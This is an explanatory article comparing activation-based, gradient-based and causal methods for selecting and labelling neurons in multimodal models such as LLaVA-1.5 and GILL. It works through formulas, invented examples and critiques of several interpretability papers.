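# Choosing which neurons to label in a multimodal model: activation, gradient and causal methods compared

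## What does it mean to choose a neuron for labelling?

A multimodal model is a neural network that handles more than one kind of data, most often text and images. A vision-language model takes a picture and a written prompt and produces text; some systems also produce pictures. Such a model contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network arrives at its output, often label neurons with short descriptions such as "horse" or "religious buildings". A label describes either what makes the neuron respond or what the neuron makes the model more likely to produce.

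Labelling takes work, and most neurons presumably have little to do with any given concept, so someone who wants the neurons behind "horse" first has to decide which ones to look at. Different methods give different answers. Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took a picture captioned "A girl is riding a horse" and looked for the neuron that mattered most for the word "horse". A gradient-based score picked a neuron whose top words were "dog", "shark", "cat" and "bird". An activation-based score picked one for "animals", and a causal score picked one for "vehicles", "trucks", "cars" and "boats". Their own score, a variant of the activation approach, picked one with "horses" and "horse" at the top. Their method did best if a good choice is a neuron whose top words match the concept, but there are other ways to judge a choice.

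### From the picture to the word

LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, is an open vision-language model with three parts in a row. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), they are a 24-layer image encoder from the CLIP family, a two-layer projector and the 32-layer language model Vicuna-7B. The encoder cuts the picture into patches and outputs one vector (a list of numbers) per patch. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), this produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The projector converts each vector to the language model's width, which is 4,096 in the 7B version. The language model then receives the 576 converted vectors together with the prompt's vectors and processes them all in the same way.

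The model produces the caption one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose it has written "A girl is riding a". The next token depends on a single vector at the last position of the sequence, and most methods use that vector to determine which neurons stand for "horse".

Call it $h$. Every layer adds something to it:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + \mathrm{attn}^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $l$ is the layer number. The term $\mathrm{attn}^{l}$ is the output of the attention block, which carries information between positions and so lets the patches that show the horse affect the next word. The term $m^{l}$ is the output of the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

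After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies $h^{L}$ by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token:

$$y_t = u_t \cdot h^{L}$$

The higher the score of "horse", the more likely the word. Both equations leave out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector as it passes through the network, so sums of this kind only approximate what the model computes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, openly omits the same steps for clarity.

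Some models generate images as well as text. GILL, the model in Fang and colleagues' horse example, passes $h^{L}$ through a further projector to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers can then select text neurons (T-neurons in the literature) for their role in producing the word "horse", and image neurons (I-neurons) for their role in producing its picture.

### What a neuron is and what it adds

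The feed-forward block in LLaVA-1.5-7B expands the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream to 11,008, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result back to 4,096. A neuron is one of those 11,008 intermediate units. Its activation $a_k^l$ is the number that neuron $k$ in layer $l$ outputs for a given input at a given token position. Its output weights $w_k^l$ are a vector of 4,096 numbers that training has fixed. The block adds up the output weights of all its neurons, each scaled by its activation:

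$$m^{l} = \sum_k a_k^l \, w_k^l$$

So a neuron always changes the residual stream along the same line, and the input determines only the size and sign of that change.

This makes it possible to label a neuron with little computation. Multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix gives one number per token, $u_t \cdot w_k^l$, which indicates how strongly the neuron promotes that token when its activation is positive. The highest-scoring tokens in this vocabulary projection can serve as the label. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) use the top ten. Like Fang and colleagues, they name each neuron by layer and index, so the "horses" neuron from the opening example is L23.U5318, number 5,318 in layer 23.

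Another way to label a neuron starts from the input. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, ran 23,000 image-text pairs through LLaVA-1.5-7B and kept the 50 samples that activated each neuron most strongly. They then gave GPT-4o examples from these samples, with the activations marked, and had it write a description. This kind of label describes what triggers the neuron, whereas a vocabulary projection describes which words it promotes. The two labels can differ and both be correct. For example, a neuron could respond to saddles and promote the word "horse".

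One technical wrinkle affects any comparison of activations. Textbook formulas compute the activation with a single set of input weights, but *EntropyPrune* (2026) describes the block in LLaVA-1.5-7B as a gated one, with two sets. For an input $x$ to the block, the activation is a product,

$$a_k = \sigma(g_k \cdot x)\,(p_k \cdot x)$$

where $g_k$ and $p_k$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. Xu and colleagues record the output of the activation function. Read literally, that is the first factor alone. The first factor hardly ever drops far below zero, while the second can take either sign, so a neuron with a large recorded value may in fact be pushing its favourite word down.

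Researchers also define "neuron" differently. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, report that some researchers mean the activation and others mean a dimension of a layer's output vector, while they use the word for an element of a layer's weights. Zhang and colleagues define it as a pair of weight vectors, one for input and one for output. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, define it as the unit of the feed-forward block, with its activation and its output weights, and Pan and Fang's formulas fit this definition too.

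### A ranking and a cut-off

How many candidates are there? The configuration in *ViCA* (2026) gives LLaVA-1.5-7B 32 layers and a feed-forward width of 11,008, which makes

$$32 \times 11{,}008 = 352{,}256$$

neurons, the same total that Xu and colleagues state. The 13B version, with 40 layers of 13,824, has 552,960. Neither figure includes the neurons of the image encoder. Nor do they include anything in the attention blocks, which neuron studies mostly leave aside. Pan and colleagues justify this by pointing out that feed-forward blocks hold two-thirds of the parameters, and LLaVA's dimensions bear them out: each layer has about 135 million weights in the feed-forward block and 67 million in attention.

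Each neuron also has a separate activation at every position. Across all neurons, the 576 image patches alone produce about 203 million activations for one picture. Pan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both reduce this number by scoring neurons only at the last position, which is used to predict the next token. This is sensible, but a score based on last-position activations will miss a neuron that fires on the patches showing the horse and is silent at the last position, even though attention may carry that neuron's contribution forward.

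Labelling the neurons for a concept begins with scoring every neuron, ranking them by score, and deciding where to cut off the list. The cut-off gets less attention than it deserves. Wang and colleagues keep the top 1%, which in LLaVA-1.5-7B is about 3,500 neurons. Pan and colleagues draw heatmaps for the top 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and use the top five per noun when they test whether the neurons matter to the caption. Fang and colleagues take the top 500 when they examine how specific their neurons are to one concept. These cut-offs are choices of convenience. When somebody reports having found "the horse neurons" of a model, a different score and cut-off could have given a largely different set.

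### Three families of scores, or two, or six

Activation-based methods rank neurons by how strongly they fire. Some versions scale this by how much each neuron's output weights promote the target word. Gradient-based methods rank neurons by how much a small change in each one's activation would change the target word's score. Causal methods alter each neuron, run the model again and rank the neurons by how much the output changes.

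Fang and colleagues divide the methods they compare into these three families, but the families overlap. In their results table, they also mark two of the gradient scores as activation scores, because those two use both the activation and the gradient.

Other authors group the methods differently. In their survey, Lin and colleagues name two main categories of neuron-level analysis, gradient-based and activation-based. They then add others, including methods that change a neuron's value and observe the effect on the prediction, and methods that project a neuron's contribution onto the vocabulary. They place both Pan's and Fang's scores in the projection category, although Fang and colleagues classify Pan's score as activation-based. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey also covers attention heads and other components, use six families. Three correspond roughly to Fang's, and the others are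 vocabulary projection, probing (training a small classifier on the model's internal states) and circuit discovery (tracing how several components work together).

So a sentence like "activation-based methods do best" can be true under one taxonomy and meaningless under another. The threefold taxonomy is practical in that it sorts methods by whether the researcher reads numbers off an ordinary run of the model, computes derivatives, or intervenes and reruns the model. Pan's score then belongs with the activation methods, since it needs only the activations and the fixed weights. Some methods are still mixed. Wang and colleagues intervene on attention heads, the sub-units of the attention block, rather than on the neurons they are scoring, and then measure how much each neuron's contribution to the answer falls.

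### What would make a selection good?

The claim that a method selects better neurons can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The claim may be about **semantic match**, how closely a selected neuron's label agrees with the concept. Pan and colleagues measure it by comparing the noun in the caption with each selected neuron's top ten tokens, using automatic text-similarity scores. These labels depend only on the model's weights, so L23.U5318 promotes "horses" whether the model is captioning a horse, a ship or a blank wall. A good match alone therefore does not show that the neuron did anything when the model processed the picture of the girl and her horse.

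It may instead be about **stability**: do the same neurons come out on top for other inputs that contain the concept? Pan and colleagues take $N$ images that share a noun, find the top $k$ neurons for each, and compute the share that all the sets have in common:

$$\frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_N|}{k}$$

In their main comparison, $N$ is 5 and $k$ is 100. Fang and colleagues do something similar with ten runs per concept. A low value counts against any method that claims to have located a concept, but a high value is harder to interpret, because a neuron that fires strongly on every input would appear in every set and score perfectly.

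Or the claim may be about **faithful selection**, meaning that the model's handling of the concept depends on the selected neurons. Only an intervention can show this, and it needs a control, because removing even randomly chosen neurons does some damage. When Wang and colleagues switched off a random 1% of neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B, performance fell by 1.2% on average across four tasks. Switching off the selected neurons should therefore do more damage than switching off random neurons matched by layer as well as number. Pan and colleagues find that their selected neurons sit mostly in the higher layers, so a control group drawn at random from the whole network would include many neurons from lower layers.

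An invented example shows how a neuron can meet some of these criteria but not others. L30.U4000 has "horse", "horses" and "pony" at the top of its vocabulary projection and appears in the top 100 for every horse picture anyone tries, so it passes on semantic match and stability. For the girl's picture, its activation is 2 and its vocabulary projection on "horse" is 0.15, so it adds 0.3 to the word's score. "Horse" scores 21 in total, and the runner-up, "bike", scores 16. Setting the neuron's activation to zero lowers "horse" to 20.7, if the few remaining computations after layer 30 change nothing else. The caption stays the same, as it would after removing most neurons picked at random, so L30.U4000 fails on faithfulness as a selection of one.

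Conversely, a neuron in layer 12 could have a vocabulary projection full of punctuation marks, which would make its label worthless. But if an attention head in layer 15 depends on that neuron to fetch information from the patches that show the horse, removing the neuron may well change the model's output to a girl riding a bike.

The result also depends on how many neurons the researcher selects from the ranking. Suppose the original L30.U4000 has nineteen near-duplicates, each of which also adds 0.3 to "horse" and nothing to "bike". Removing any one of the twenty doesn't change the caption, but removing all twenty lowers "horse" by 6 points to 15, below "bike". A researcher would therefore report that the model depends on the selection if it included all twenty neurons, but not if it included only one.

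## How do activation-based methods score a neuron?

The simplest activation-based score is the activation itself. For example, after the model has written "A girl is riding a", we record every neuron's activation at the last position and rank the neurons from highest to lowest. Pan and colleagues use this ranking as their baseline, and Fang and colleagues include raw activation among the methods they compare.

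The word "horse" affects the calculation only by determining when the researcher reads the activations, which is just before the model produces the word. A neuron that tracks grammar could therefore outrank every neuron related to horses. In Fang and colleagues' example, raw activation selects the same "animals" neuron for "horse" and for a generated picture of a dog.

Raw activations are also hard to compare between neurons because they have no common unit. Suppose we double the input weights $p_k$ of one neuron in the gated block of LLaVA-1.5-7B and halve its output weights $w_k$. Its activation doubles, which moves it up the ranking, but the vector $a_k w_k$ that it adds to the residual stream is unchanged, so the model gives the same output for every input.

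### Statistics over many inputs

One picture is a small sample, so several groups pool activations over many inputs. *MINER* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) looks for neurons specific to a modality, such as text, images or audio. *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2024) looks for neurons specific to a domain, such as medical images or documents. Wang and colleagues later used their own versions of such scores as baselines, which differ from the originals in important ways.

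| Score | Activations pooled | Neurons selected |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation, as in Pan and colleagues | last position of one input | highest |
| Mean activation, as in Wang and colleagues | largest value across all positions of each input, averaged over inputs | highest |
| Activation probability, as in Huang and colleagues | all tokens of one modality | highest |
| Activation probability, as in Wang and colleagues | largest value across all positions of each input | highest |
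| Entropy across domains, as in Huo and colleagues | all tokens of each domain | lowest |
| On/off entropy, as in Wang and colleagues | largest value across all positions of each input | highest |

**Mean activation.** For each input $x$, Wang and colleagues take the neuron's largest activation at any position $i$, then average the absolute values over a dataset $D$:

$$\tilde a_k^l(x) = \max_i a_{k,i}^l(x), \qquad \mu_k^l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left|\tilde a_k^l(x)\right|$$

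Scoring neurons by their mean activation favours those that are always active. If one picture in ten shows a horse, a neuron that reaches 20 on horses and stays at zero otherwise has a mean of 2, while a neuron that reaches 5 on every picture has a mean of 5.

Xu and colleagues sort neurons by type rather than ranking them by average strength, although Wang and colleagues credit them with scoring by mean activation. They take each neuron's 50 top samples and check which kind of token produces the high activations. A sample counts as visually activated if more than four image tokens exceed an activation of 2, and as text-activated if more than two text tokens exceed 3 (presumably on the scale they use elsewhere, where 10 is the neuron's own maximum). The shares of the 50 samples that are visual, textual, both or neither are the neuron's probabilities of belonging to each type. In LLaVA-1.5-7B,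 about 5.4% of the neurons are classed as visual with a probability above 80%, and 14.2% as textual. The "mean activation" results in Wang and colleagues' tables therefore don't apply to Xu and colleagues' method.

**Activation probability.** Huang and colleagues count how often a neuron's activation is above zero among the $I_m$ tokens of modality $m$:

$$P_k^l(m) = \frac{1}{I_m}\sum_{i=1}^{I_m} \mathbb{1}\left[a_{k,i}^l > 0\right]$$

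The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Doubling a neuron's activations no longer changes its score, but an activation of 0.01 now counts as much as one of 10. Huang and colleagues object to the measure because one neuron may fire weakly all the time while another contributes more by firing strongly on a few tokens.

Huang and colleagues score a neuron with a weighted sum of five quantities: its activation probability, its mean activation, its maximum activation and two averages weighted by attention. One of these averages weights the neuron's activation on each token by how much attention other positions pay to that token. This is meant to raise the scores of neurons that fire only on the image patches, which last-position scores miss. But the weighting can have very little effect, because the formula applies a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the sum)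 to attention values that have already been through one. These values lie between 0 and 1, so no token can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, and with hundreds of tokens most weights will be nearly equal. In the paper's ablation study, the plain mean and the two attention-weighted averages give almost identical results.

Wang and colleagues' version of activation probability counts inputs instead of tokens. An input counts as soon as the neuron's activation exceeds zero at any position. This is a very low bar for a model that reads 576 image tokens plus a prompt. If a neuron is above zero at just 1% of 600 positions, independently of one another, the chance that it passes the bar at least once is

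$$1 - 0.99^{600} \approx 99.8\%$$

Real activations are not independent, since neighbouring patches look alike, but many neurons probably still end up close to 100%. The ranking among them would then depend on a few inputs.

**Activation probability entropy.** Huo and colleagues compute a neuron's activation probability separately for five domains: common scenes, medicine, documents, driving and remote sensing. They pool all the tokens in each domain, with roughly equal totals of around 20 million in LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA-1.5. They then rescale the five probabilities so that they add up to 1 and compute the entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread:

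$$H_k = -\sum_{j=1}^{5} p'_{k,j} \log p'_{k,j}$$

They keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. A neuron that fires equally often in all five domains has the maximum entropy, about 1.61 with natural logarithms. A neuron that fires on 32% of remote-sensing tokens and 2% of the tokens in each other domain has rescaled probabilities of 0.8 for remote sensing and 0.05 for each of the other four, so its entropy is 0.78.

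Because of the rescaling, a neuron that fires on 0.32% and 0.02% of tokens also scores 0.78, although it's almost never active. Huo and colleagues then assign a selected neuron to a domain only if its original activation probability in that domain exceeds a threshold.

The score that Wang and colleagues call by the same name is nearly the opposite. It measures how unpredictable a neuron's on/off state is across the inputs of a single task:

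$$H_k = -p_k \log p_k - (1-p_k)\log(1-p_k)$$

This baseline selects the neurons with the highest scores, which are those active for half the inputs. It doesn't compare domains, so these neurons need not be specific to anything. Its poor results therefore provide little evidence about how well Huo and colleagues' method works.

### The direct contribution score

None of these statistics involves the output weights, so none can distinguish a neuron that promotes "horse" from one that suppresses it. Pan and colleagues' score can. Their derivation writes the last hidden state as the input embedding $h^0$ plus everything the layers add to the residual stream:

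$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{attn}^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_k a_k^l\, w_k^l$$

Multiplying both sides by the unembedding row $u_t$ of the target token splits the token's score in the same way:

$$y_t = u_t \cdot h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_t \cdot \mathrm{attn}^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_k a_k^l\,(u_t \cdot w_k^l)$$

Every neuron now has a term of its own, which is its direct contribution score:

$$s_{k,t}^l = a_k^l\,(u_t \cdot w_k^l)$$

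Pan and colleagues compute each neuron's score at the last position, for the token the model is about to produce, and rank neurons from all layers together, from highest score to lowest. The score counts as activation-based only because it needs no gradient.

Three invented neurons show how much this changes:

| Neuron | Activation | Vocabulary projection on "horse" | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
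| A | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| C | −2 | −0.35 | 0.70 |

Raw activation ranks neuron A first and C last, while direct contribution reverses the order. Neuron C's output weights point away from "horse", but its activation is negative, so it raises the word's logit. A label made from its highest-scoring tokens would not mention horses. Gated blocks can produce negative activations, so anyone who uses this score should check the activation's sign before reading the label.

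### What the derivation leaves out

Pan and colleagues consider only the feed-forward terms. The embedding and attention terms they omit may account for much of $y_t$, so even the top-ranked neurons may explain only a small part of why the model outputs "horse".

A bigger problem is that the terms are not independent. In the earlier example, an attention head in layer 15 relies on a neuron in layer 12 to fetch information about the horse. Suppose the neuron's output weights add 0.1 to "horse" directly, and the head and the layers after it add another 1.9 only because the neuron fired. The neuron's score is 0.1, since the sum correctly counts the 1.9 under attention and later neurons, but removing the neuron would lower "horse" by 2. The direct contribution score is therefore less reliable for neurons in earlier layers and most reliable for those in the last layer, because no later layer uses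 their output.

The derivation also leaves out normalisation. For most of the normalisation steps this doesn't matter, because their effects are already included in the activations the researcher records. The exception is the final step, between $h^L$ and the unembedding matrix. Huo and colleagues include it when they decode intermediate hidden states into words, but Pan and colleagues leave it out. In LLaVA's language model, this step divides the vector by a measure of its size and multiplies each of its 4,096 entries by a learned factor. The division doesn't affect the order of the neurons, because it is the same for all of them on a given input. The learned factors can affect the order, because they stretch some directions more than others. Multiplying $u_t$ by those factors before computing the score corrects for this.

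The score also does not compare "horse" with any other word. A neuron that adds 0.5 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary scores 0.5 for "horse" without changing any probabilities. Subtracting the neuron's contribution to a rival such as "bike", or its average contribution over the vocabulary, would remove this uniform contribution from the score.

### Words of more than one token

The target $t$ is a single token, but many nouns consist of several, so Pan and colleagues use the first token to represent the noun. This works for "horse" if the word is one token. However, in a LLaVA output that Xu and colleagues reproduce, "doughnuts" is split into "d", "ough", "n" and "uts". A search for doughnut neurons would rank neurons by how strongly they promote the token "d".

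Wang and colleagues build a target from the whole answer instead. For short answers they add up the unembedding vectors of all the tokens and rescale the sum to length 1. For captions they first weight each token by its rarity,

$$\alpha(v) = \log\frac{N+1}{\mathrm{df}(v)+1} + 1$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\mathrm{df}(v)$ the number whose reference captions contain token $v$. With their 7,000 examples, a token that occurs in all of them gets a weight of 1, and one that occurs in 69 gets 5.6. So "horse" counts for more than "a". The direct contribution is then the product of the neuron's activation, its output weights and this combined target vector.

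The score no longer measures a neuron's response to a single concept, so a neuron for "girl" and a neuron for "horse" can score equally well on the same caption. Wang and colleagues also take the activations from the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to write the caption's first word. This would miss a neuron that becomes active only after "riding a". That matters less for their purpose of finding neurons important to captioning as a task than it would for finding horse neurons.

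### Adding raw activation back in

Fang and colleagues begin with the same direct contribution and change it twice. Their first change makes it stricter. For each neuron they find the word to which it contributes most, and set its score to zero for every other word:

$$s_k^l = \begin{cases} a_k^l\,(u_t \cdot w_k^l) & \text{if } t \text{ is the neuron's top word} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

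This rule removes neurons that promote everything a little. It also gives a neuron with a positive activation credit for "horse" only if "horse" is the first word of its label, so the score partly builds in the semantic match that Fang and colleagues later use to test it. Applied literally, the rule would give no credit to their own neuron L23.U5318, whose top listed word is "horses". Presumably they treat forms of the same word more loosely in practice.

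The other change concerns influence through later layers. Fang and colleagues recognise that the direct contribution misses it, but they want to avoid gradients because of the computing time. As a substitute they use raw activation, on the reasoning that a strongly active neuron may have a large indirect effect. They pass both quantities through a softmax over all neurons and keep the larger result:

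$$\hat s_k^l = \max\left\{ \frac{e^{s_k^l}}{\sum_{l',k'} e^{s_{k'}^{l'}}},\; \frac{e^{a_k^l}}{\sum_{l',k'} e^{a_{k'}^{l'}}} \right\}$$

The score combines its terms by taking their maximum rather than their sum or product, because $s_k^l$ already contains the activation, and adding or multiplying would count it twice. For generated images, a measure of which parts of $h^L$ matter to the relevant region of the picture replaces the word's unembedding row.

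Fang and colleagues call this step a "heuristic optimization", which seems right. A neuron indirectly influences "horse" if later layers use what it adds in a way that makes "horse" more likely. Its activation doesn't show whether this happens. Wang and colleagues point out that a highly active neuron may respond to several unrelated things, suppress the answer, or add information that later attention filters out. All three kinds of neuron would get a high score under this method. The layer-12 neuron from the earlier example gets a higher score only if its activation is large, regardless of what the attention head does with its output.

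The softmax puts both quantities on a scale that adds up to 1, which Fang and colleagues describe as ensuring fair competition, but the outcome still depends on their original numerical range. Suppose a model has 500,000 neurons and nearly all values of both kinds are close to zero. Both softmax denominators are then about 500,000, so the outcome depends on whether $s_k^l$ or $a_k^l$ is larger. For a neuron with a positive activation, the direct contribution is larger only if the vocabulary projection exceeds 1. A neuron with an activation of 4 and a projection of 0.2 would get its score from raw activation alone.

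If one unrelated neuron now fires at 15, it adds $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million, to the denominator on the activation side, which divides every other neuron's activation term by about 7.5. Many neurons that previously got their score from raw activation may now get it from direct contribution, even though their own activations and contributions haven't changed. Fang and colleagues report that the combined score beats either half alone in their experiments. This supports using it on similar models, but it is little evidence that raw activation measures indirect influence.

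### Contrasts and degrees of membership

Another way to deal with neurons that are always on is to compare inputs with and without the concept. The simplest version subtracts one mean from the other:

$$d_k^l = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} a_k^l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} a_k^l(x)$$

Here $D_+$ contains pictures with a horse and $D_-$ contains pictures without one. The researcher still has to choose the token positions, and neurons with high scores are selected. A neuron that averages 6 on everything scores 0, while one that averages 2 on horses and 0.1 elsewhere scores 1.9. Dividing the difference by the neuron's standard deviation also solves the problem of units, because doubling all its activations then leaves the score unchanged. Huo and colleagues' entropy is a similar contrast, but it compares frequencies across five domains instead of averages across two sets.

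The contrast score depends heavily on the pictures without the concept. If the concept is horses and those pictures show kitchens and offices, neurons for grass, fences and saddles will score as high as neurons for horses. Pictures of cows in the same fields make a better comparison, although saddle neurons would probably still score high. The contrast measures only what makes a neuron fire. To find neurons that promote the word "horse", one could apply the same subtraction to direct contribution scores.

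*Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Feiyu Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses fuzzy sets to handle concepts that don't fit into a single token. A fuzzy set gives each neuron a degree of membership between 0 and 1, instead of simply including or excluding it. A neuron for farm animals might belong to "horse" to degree 0.7 and to "cow" to degree 0.6, and these degrees need not add up to 1. This suits concepts that many neurons share. It also softens the cut-off of methods such as a top-500 list, which counts the 500th neuron fully and the 501st not at all, even if their scores are almost the same.

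## How do gradient-based methods score a neuron?

The direct contribution score leaves out what later layers do with a neuron's output, but gradient-based scores include it, at least approximately. The gradient of the "horse" score $y_t$ with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which $y_t$ changes for a very small change in the activation, including effects through all later layers. If the gradient is 0.3, raising the activation from 2 to 2.01 raises the "horse" score by about 0.003.

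We could measure the slopes by nudging one neuron at a time and rerunning the model, but in LLaVA-1.5-7B that would take 352,256 reruns for the last position alone. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also supplies gradients during training, finds all the slopes in a single pass from the output back to the input. It starts with how "horse" responds to a small change in the last hidden state. From this and the derivatives of the last layer, it computes how "horse" responds to a change in the residual stream one layer earlier, and so on down to the first layer. At layer $l$ and token position $i$, the result is a vector of 4,096 numbers:

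$$\delta_i^l = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial h_i^l}$$

A neuron affects the output only through the vector it adds to the residual stream, so its slope is a single dot product:

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial a_{k,i}^l} = w_k^l \cdot \delta_i^l$$

The vocabulary projection $u_t \cdot w_k^l$ has the same form, with $u_t$ in place of $\delta_i^l$. For neurons in the last layer, at the last position, the two vectors are equal apart from the final normalisation. In earlier layers, $\delta_i^l$ also reflects how later attention heads and neurons would respond to a small addition to the residual stream. A neuron that fires only on the patches showing the horse can have a nonzero slope, although last-position scores miss it.

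### From a slope to a score

The plain gradient score is the slope itself:

$$G_k = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial a_k}$$

The plain gradient measures sensitivity, which can be high for a neuron that is almost inactive. A neuron with an activation of 0.001 and a slope of 3 outranks one with an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.5, although the second presumably contributes far more to "horse". Like raw activation, the gradient also depends on the units of activation, because rescaling the weights to double a neuron's activation halves its slope.

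Gradient × activation solves both problems:

$$GA_k = a_k \, \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial a_k}$$

The score comes from a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes the output is linear in the neuron's activation. If it is, setting the activation to zero would lower the output for "horse" by exactly $GA_k$. The layer-12 neuron discussed earlier contributes 0.1 directly. Gradient × activation also counts the 1.9 that later layers add, for a total of 2 if those layers respond linearly.

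*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares a neuron's activation on the actual input with its activation on a counterfactual input, instead of with zero, and multiplies the difference by the slope. For a picture, the counterfactual could be the same scene with a bike instead of the horse. The score then estimates the effect of activation patching, and a neuron that responds equally to both pictures scores zero.

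### Integrated gradients

If the output isn't a straight line, the slope at the current activation may say little about the slope on the way to zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), average the slope along the way. They defined the method for a network's inputs, such as pixels, but it works for activations as well. For a set of neurons with activations $a$ and baseline values $a'$, the score of neuron $k$ is

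$$IG_k = (a_k - a'_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial a_k}\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the activations in the set move together from the baseline to their actual values. In practice, researchers average the slope at about 16 or 20 evenly spaced points.

The main attraction is completeness. The scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the actual run:

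$$\sum_k IG_k = y_t(a) - y_t(a')$$

Gradient × activation has no such property. Suppose an attention head uses two neurons from the same layer and adds the product of their activations to "horse". With activations of 2 and 3, it adds 6. We can compare the scores with what happens when we remove one neuron at a time:

| | Neuron with activation 2 | Neuron with activation 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
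| Gradient × activation | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, both scaled together | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Actual loss from removing this neuron alone | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Integrated gradients divide the 6 points between the neurons without double counting, but each neuron's score is only half the effect of removing that neuron. Completeness therefore guarantees that the scores add up to the total, but not that each score predicts the effect of an ablation. If we scale a single neuron and leave the others alone, its score does match the effect of ablating it, because the sum has only one term. But then it would be simpler to ablate the neuron and rerun the model.

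Completeness isn't unique to integrated gradients either. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), a curved path from the baseline to the input also gives scores that add up correctly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. They need several further axioms to identify it uniquely.

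The baseline determines what the scores explain. For inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image or a zero embedding vector, and note that there is usually a baseline for which the network's prediction is close to zero. With such a baseline, the scores add up to roughly the whole prediction. For neurons, the usual baseline is zero, but switching off a whole layer puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, where its output for "horse" could be almost anything.

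A neuron whose activation equals its baseline always scores zero. A neuron that activates at 5 on every picture can therefore score high for "horse" with a baseline of zero, but it scores zero if the baseline is its average activation. Researchers can also draw many baselines at random and average the resulting scores. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that these averaged scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the mean output over the baselines.

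Layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer by fixed rules that keep the total constant. *CRANE* (2026) uses it to score feed-forward neurons in multilingual language models, adding up each neuron's share over all tokens.

### Finding image neurons in a text-only model

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) applied a gradient score to a captioning model. They wanted to know where such a model turns visual information into words, so they chose one whose language model was trained only on text. The model, LiMBeR, combines the language model GPT-J with BEIT, an image encoder trained on images without text. GPT-J's weights stay frozen, and only a linear projection was trained to connect the two. This projection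 is a matrix that converts each of BEIT's 196 patch vectors from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. GPT-J receives the converted vectors followed by the words "A picture of", and continues with a caption.

The translation into words could happen in the projection or inside GPT-J. To find out, Schwettmann and colleagues looked up the five tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary nearest to each projected patch from 1,000 images. These tokens fitted the images no better than tokens near random vectors. The average CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a text matches an image, was 19.17 for the real patches and 19.22 for the random vectors. GPT-J can caption the images, so the projected vectors must contain information about them, but apparently not in the form of words.

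They then looked for the neurons inside GPT-J that do the translating. The target $c$ is the first noun in the caption, or its first token if it has several. For neuron $k$ at image patch $p$, the score is

$$g_{k,c} = Z_p^k \, \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_p^k}$$

where $Z$ is the neuron's value before the activation function. For strongly active neurons this is practically the same as gradient × activation, because GPT-J's activation function leaves large positive values almost unchanged. For mildly negative values, the two can differ. Schwettmann and colleagues call the score "a rough heuristic" for the effect of ablating the neuron. GPT-J has 28 layers of 16,384 neurons, so one backward pass yields about 90 million scores per image, one for each neuron at each patch.

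They labeled the neurons using the vocabulary projection. For each image, they took the 100 highest-scoring neurons, decoded the top ten tokens of each, and kept a neuron as interpretable if at least seven were English words of three letters or more. About half passed. One of them, neuron 2019 in layer 14, responds to horses and has "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden" among its top tokens.

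The labels matched the images about as well as GPT-J's own captions did, with a CLIPScore of 23.43 against 23.62. When Schwettmann and colleagues paired the labels with the wrong images, the score fell to 21.74. They took the maximum score for each image, so the figure probably reflects the best of many neurons. Across 12 object categories, the neurons' active regions also tended to overlap with the object's outline more than those of random neurons from the same layers did.

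For the ablation check, they removed neurons in order of score and measured the probability of the noun. Removing the top 6,400, about 1.4% of all neurons, lowered it by 80% on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Because this control matches both the layers and the number of neurons, the result is strong evidence that the model depends on the selected neurons for that noun. It doesn't show that those neurons are specific to the concept, because removing neurons that GPT-J needs for any caption would also lower the noun's probability.

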